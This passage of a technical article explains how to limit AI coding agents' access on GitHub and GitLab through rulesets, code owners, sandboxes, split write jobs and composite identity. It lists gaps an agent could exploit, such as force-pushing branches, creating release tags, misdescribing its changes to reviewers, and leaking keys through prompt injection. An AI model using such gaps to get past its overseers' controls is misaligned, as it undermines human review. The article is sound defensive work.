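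3. The owner creates a ruleset for `main` that requires a pull request, an approval from a code owner and a passing `test` reported by GitHub Actions. It dismisses approvals after a new push and blocks force pushes and deletion. Its bypass list is empty.
4. The CODEOWNERS file assigns every file to the five people by name.

The fourth step follows Manji's proposal to list only people as code owners. The agent's permission to open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, but its approvals don't satisfy the code-owner rule because the app isn't listed in the CODEOWNERS file. Manji notes that another project moved its agent to its own app in October 2026 after finding the same problem that Bashi AI found.

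This set-up still lets one person put agent code into `main`, because the developer who asks for a change can also approve it. Requiring two approvals would normally bring in a second person. The agent cannot approve its own pull requests, so two people would have to approve them, including a code owner, unless the team has another app or a workflow that can give one of the approvals. On a developer's pull request, the agent could give one approval, but a colleague who is a code owner would still have to give the other.

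Requiring a second approval adds a lot of review work for a small team. If the agent opens ten pull requests a day, two approvals each come to 20 reviews, or four a day for each person on a team of five, in addition to reviewing each other's work. A team might require two approvals only on its release branch and one on `main`.

A separate app also lets a sole maintainer approve the agent's pull requests, so a required review works for those. The maintainer's own changes still need a way past the review requirement, such as a bypass entry for pull requests only. The agent cannot use that entry as long as it cannot reach the maintainer's credentials.

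### What the agent can still damage

The ruleset in the third step protects only `main`. Permission to write code covers every branch and tag in the repository, so the agent could still force push over a developer's working branch or delete it. If the shop deploys on every new release tag, the agent could start a deployment by creating one. It could also merge a developer's approved pull request before the developer was ready, or dismiss a colleague's request for changes.

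The owner can close most of these gaps with two new rulesets and one new setting. The first ruleset restricts creating, updating and deleting all branches except those whose names start with `agent/`. Its bypass list includes the five people but not the app. Because this ruleset contains no other rules, bypassing it does not exempt the five people from the review and test requirements on `main`. The second ruleset applies the same restrictions and bypass list to all tags. The new setting, in the `main` ruleset, lets only the five people dismiss reviews.

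| What the agent tries | With the first ruleset | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Push directly to `main`, force push to it or delete it | Refused | Refused |
| Change a rule or a bypass list | Refused | Refused |
| Report a passing `test` itself | Refused | Refused |
| Approve a developer's pull request | Recorded, but doesn't meet the code-owner rule | The same |
| Merge an approved pull request into `main` | Allowed | Refused |
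| Dismiss a request for changes | Allowed | Refused |
| Force push to a developer's branch or delete it | Allowed | Refused |
| Create a release tag | Allowed | Refused |
| Force push to an `agent/` branch or delete it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Close or retitle a developer's pull request | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read all the code and its history | Allowed | Allowed |

The refusal in the fifth row may be stricter than the team wants. Manji would let agents merge, preferably through a merge queue, because the approvals and tests have already happened by then. If agents can't merge, a developer has to press the merge button or turn on auto-merge. A team that prefers to let agents merge can leave `main` out of the second ruleset.

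A developer who pushes a fix to an `agent/` branch should keep a copy, since the agent can overwrite it. The other things the agent can still do are mostly nuisances. If it closes a pull request, anyone can reopen it, and the event shows the agent's name.

Bad code is a more serious risk, because the agent chooses what the reviewers see and can misrepresent the change in its description. If a hurried colleague approves the change, it can enter `main`, and no permission setting can prevent that. The agent's code also runs before anyone has approved it, because opening a pull request starts the tests. If the test workflow can read a production password, code in the pull request can use it. The team should give that workflow a read-only token and no secrets, or make it wait until a person has looked at the change.

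These limits also apply to anybody who steals the agent's token. For up to an hour, the thief could copy the shop's code, change `agent/` branches and open or close pull requests. With the owner's classic token, the thief could change every repository in the organization and its rules until somebody noticed.

### Copilot cloud agent's single branch

GitHub has built similar limits into Copilot cloud agent, so teams that use it don't have to set them up. According to GitHub, only people with write access can give the agent work, and comments from anyone else never reach it. The agent can push to only one branch, usually a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`. If somebody mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent uses that pull request's branch instead. It cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly and can make only what GitHub calls simple push operations.

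The agent opens its pull requests as drafts and cannot mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them. The limits on the shop's agent, in contrast, depend on whether the owner remembered to protect tags and working branches.

Because of the exception for existing pull requests, Copilot can sometimes write to a branch that contains a colleague's work. If "simple" excludes force pushes, as it seems to, the agent can add unwanted commits there but cannot remove the colleague's commits.

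Copilot can still read code and other sensitive information, and GitHub acknowledges that Copilot could leak this information by accident or because of malicious input. To reduce this risk, GitHub restricts the agent's internet access and provides two separate stores for secrets. In GitHub's guide for companies, administrators put the secrets Copilot needs in one store and leave the rest among the repository's Actions secrets, which Copilot's sessions cannot read.

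The guide also recommends assigning code owners to the files that configure Copilot and its connections to outside tools. Editing these files can change what the agent does in later sessions, so a person should approve each edit, even if it looks trivial. The same advice applies to any agent that reads its instructions from the repository.

These protections are part of the cloud service. A developer who runs Copilot's command-line tool on a laptop may be giving it their own GitHub login, and the one-branch limit does not apply to that tool.

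### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows goes further by giving the agent no write access. It runs Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini inside GitHub Actions for recurring jobs such as sorting bug reports, investigating failed tests and updating documentation. A developer writes the instructions in plain language, and a compiler turns them into an ordinary workflow file. The tool became generally available for repositories on github.com on 28 October 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

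Suppose the shop wants an agent to correct its documentation every night. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how such a run proceeds:

1. The agent's job starts with read-only permissions, in a container whose network access goes through a firewall. The agent reads the code and writes its corrections inside the container.
2. When the agent wants to open a pull request, it can only record a request to do so, together with its changes. The request goes into a file, and nothing in the repository changes.
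3. After the agent has finished, a second job without write permission examines the file. A second AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
4. Otherwise a third job, with permission to write code and pull requests, opens the pull request. It follows limits that the developer set in advance, such as one pull request per run.

The agent never holds the token with write access. GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent therefore cannot directly change the repository. That follows from the design if the containers isolate the agent and the developer has configured the workflow as intended. A developer could instead run a coding agent's command-line tool in a normal workflow, but InfoQ (2026) reports GitHub's warning that this would give the agent more privileges than its task needs.

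The third job is also a convenient place for human control. Rojas notes that a workflow's author can require a reviewer's approval before any job that writes. The reviewer can then stop a bad change before it becomes a branch or pull request, but somebody has to be available each time.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists the requests that a developer can permit, and some are far more powerful than opening a pull request. An experimental one merges a pull request once it meets the applicable policies. Another approves a workflow run that is waiting for approval, a step that GitHub leaves to a person by default on Copilot's pull requests. A developer who permits both removes much of the protection that the separation was meant to provide, because the agent can then request a merge even though it holds no write token.

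Developers can also add their own jobs that act on the agent's output. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections cover neither these jobs nor workflows that receive direct write permissions. GitHub provides a strict mode in which the compiler rejects write permissions for the agent.

Tokens from outside the workflow are another gap. According to GitHub's FAQ, an agent needs a personal access token to read a second repository. GitHub's security design cannot correct a token that is too broad, so the shop should use a fine-grained token limited to reading the repositories in question. Some agents fail inside a container, so GitHub offers a looser mode that gives them access to the machine's home folder and some of its environment variables.

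The check in the second job is useful but not independent. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent it examines, so it may miss the same problems, and it reads text that the agent wrote. A team can add conventional scanners for secrets and insecure code, which don't share those weaknesses.

Branch rules still apply to the job that writes. If that job uses the workflow token, Claerhout's observations apply too, so tests may not start on the pull request and a push allow-list would keep the job from merging. GitHub lets developers supply an app's token for the writing jobs, which should avoid both problems, and the agent doesn't see that token either.

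Copilot cloud agent is better for writing a feature because a developer can comment on its pull request and ask for changes. Agentic Workflows suits the nightly documentation job, where the output is small and predictable and nobody needs to talk to the agent while it works.

### GitLab's service accounts and composite identity

GitLab's equivalent of a machine account is a service account, which belongs to a group or project instead of a person. GitLab (2026) uses service accounts for scheduled automations, a beta feature in version 19.6 that runs agents in the background as often as every 15 minutes. Each automation has its own service account with scoped permissions, so the audit record separates the agent's activity from people's. On GitHub, every workflow that uses the built-in token appears under the same name.

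The same release takes the opposite approach to requests from Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anyone on the team can mention `@GitLab` in a thread to start an agent. The agent runs with that person's GitLab permissions, regardless of who else has written in the thread, so an agent started by a maintainer can do more than one started by a developer.

GitLab's composite identity combines the two approaches. It links the service account to the person who asked for the work and allows a request only if both have access. Suppose the shop's code is on GitLab, where maintainers may push to `main` and the agent's service account has the developer role, which lets it push only to working branches. The agent then can't push to `main`, even when a maintainer asked for the work.

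| Request | Service account alone | Requester's permissions | Composite identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer asks the agent to push to `main` | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| A developer asks it to push to a working branch | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Someone who can only read the code asks it to push to a working branch | Accepted | Refused | Refused |

If the agent relies on the service account's permissions alone, a person without write access to the code could get the agent to change it for them. If it uses the requester's permissions instead, it can do whatever a maintainer can do when a maintainer makes the request. Limiting the agent to permissions that both the service account and the requester have avoids both problems.

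It cannot be narrower than the two accounts, though. If the team gives the service account the maintainer role to get a failing job working, a maintainer's request can reach `main` again. A scheduled automation starts without anyone requesting it at that moment, so its limits presumably have to come from its own account.

When a GitHub app uses a person's access token, it can do only what both the app and the person are allowed to do, but GitHub shows the activity under the person's name. A GitHub team therefore has to choose between this limit and a separate name for the agent. GitLab's composite identity is meant to provide both.

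### Cost and friction

Registering an app takes longer than letting an agent use the login already on the laptop, because somebody has to choose the permissions, store the private key and run the program that produces tokens. For a personal project, a narrower token on the developer's account may be enough. A company does most of this work once, and the app needs no seat. The app's owner should check its permissions again whenever the agent gets a new job.

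Running costs are easier to measure for Agentic Workflows. The default limit on AI use is $10 a run, so a workflow that runs every hour could cost up to $240 a day, plus GitHub's charge for computing time. Most runs should cost less, but GitHub warns that its figures are estimates and may not match the AI provider's bill. Separating the writing from the agent also adds one job to each run.

Waiting for people is probably the larger drawback. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that requiring a person to approve each workflow run on Copilot's pull requests slows down testing, because nobody can tell whether the agent's code works until someone approves the run. Turning this approval off is reasonable if the workflows have no secrets and only read access, but it is worth keeping in a repository whose tests use a production password.

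Each refusal also gives the team a reason to widen the agent's permissions. The engineer in Dodds's example ticked the broadest scope to stop the error messages, and an owner could grant an app overly broad permissions for the same reason. GitHub's refusals at least identify the missing access, as in Claerhout's case, where one entry on one list was enough to fix the problem.

### Found and leaked credentials

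The app's limits don't apply if the agent uses a developer's `gh` login or SSH key that it finds on the same machine, so the second step in the five-person set-up puts the agent on a machine without developers' credentials.

Many teams will want to keep agents on their laptops, where a sandbox can impose some of the same limits. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) made local sandboxes for Copilot generally available on Windows, macOS and Linux. They can limit which files an agent's commands can read and whether those commands can use the Git and `gh` credentials. A company can require the sandbox and set policies that its developers cannot weaken, so it is harder to get around than a local Git hook. The sandbox covers only what Copilot starts, so a developer who also uses Claude Code needs a second sandbox with its own settings.

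InfoQ (2026) explains that agents on a shared machine in GitHub Actions may be able to read environment variables, configuration files and other data from the running job, so Agentic Workflows keeps its secrets in later jobs. A team that runs an agent in an ordinary workflow should assume that the agent can read anything the job can.

An agent may also give away a credential it is supposed to have. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that researchers used planted text to make three popular agents leak keys and access tokens.

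No vendor can promise that this won't happen again, so the agent's token should be of little use to a thief. An app's one-hour token for one repository is less useful to a thief than a machine account's token that never expires. Keeping the app off bypass lists also matters, because a thief could use any bypass the agent has.

GitLab has begun to automate the clean-up of leaked tokens. When its scanner finds an active personal access token in a project's code, a beta feature revokes the token, creates a replacement and stores it in GitLab's secrets manager. An agent then opens a merge request that removes the old token from the code. The replacement has the same permissions as the original, so if those were too broad, the owner has to narrow them by hand.
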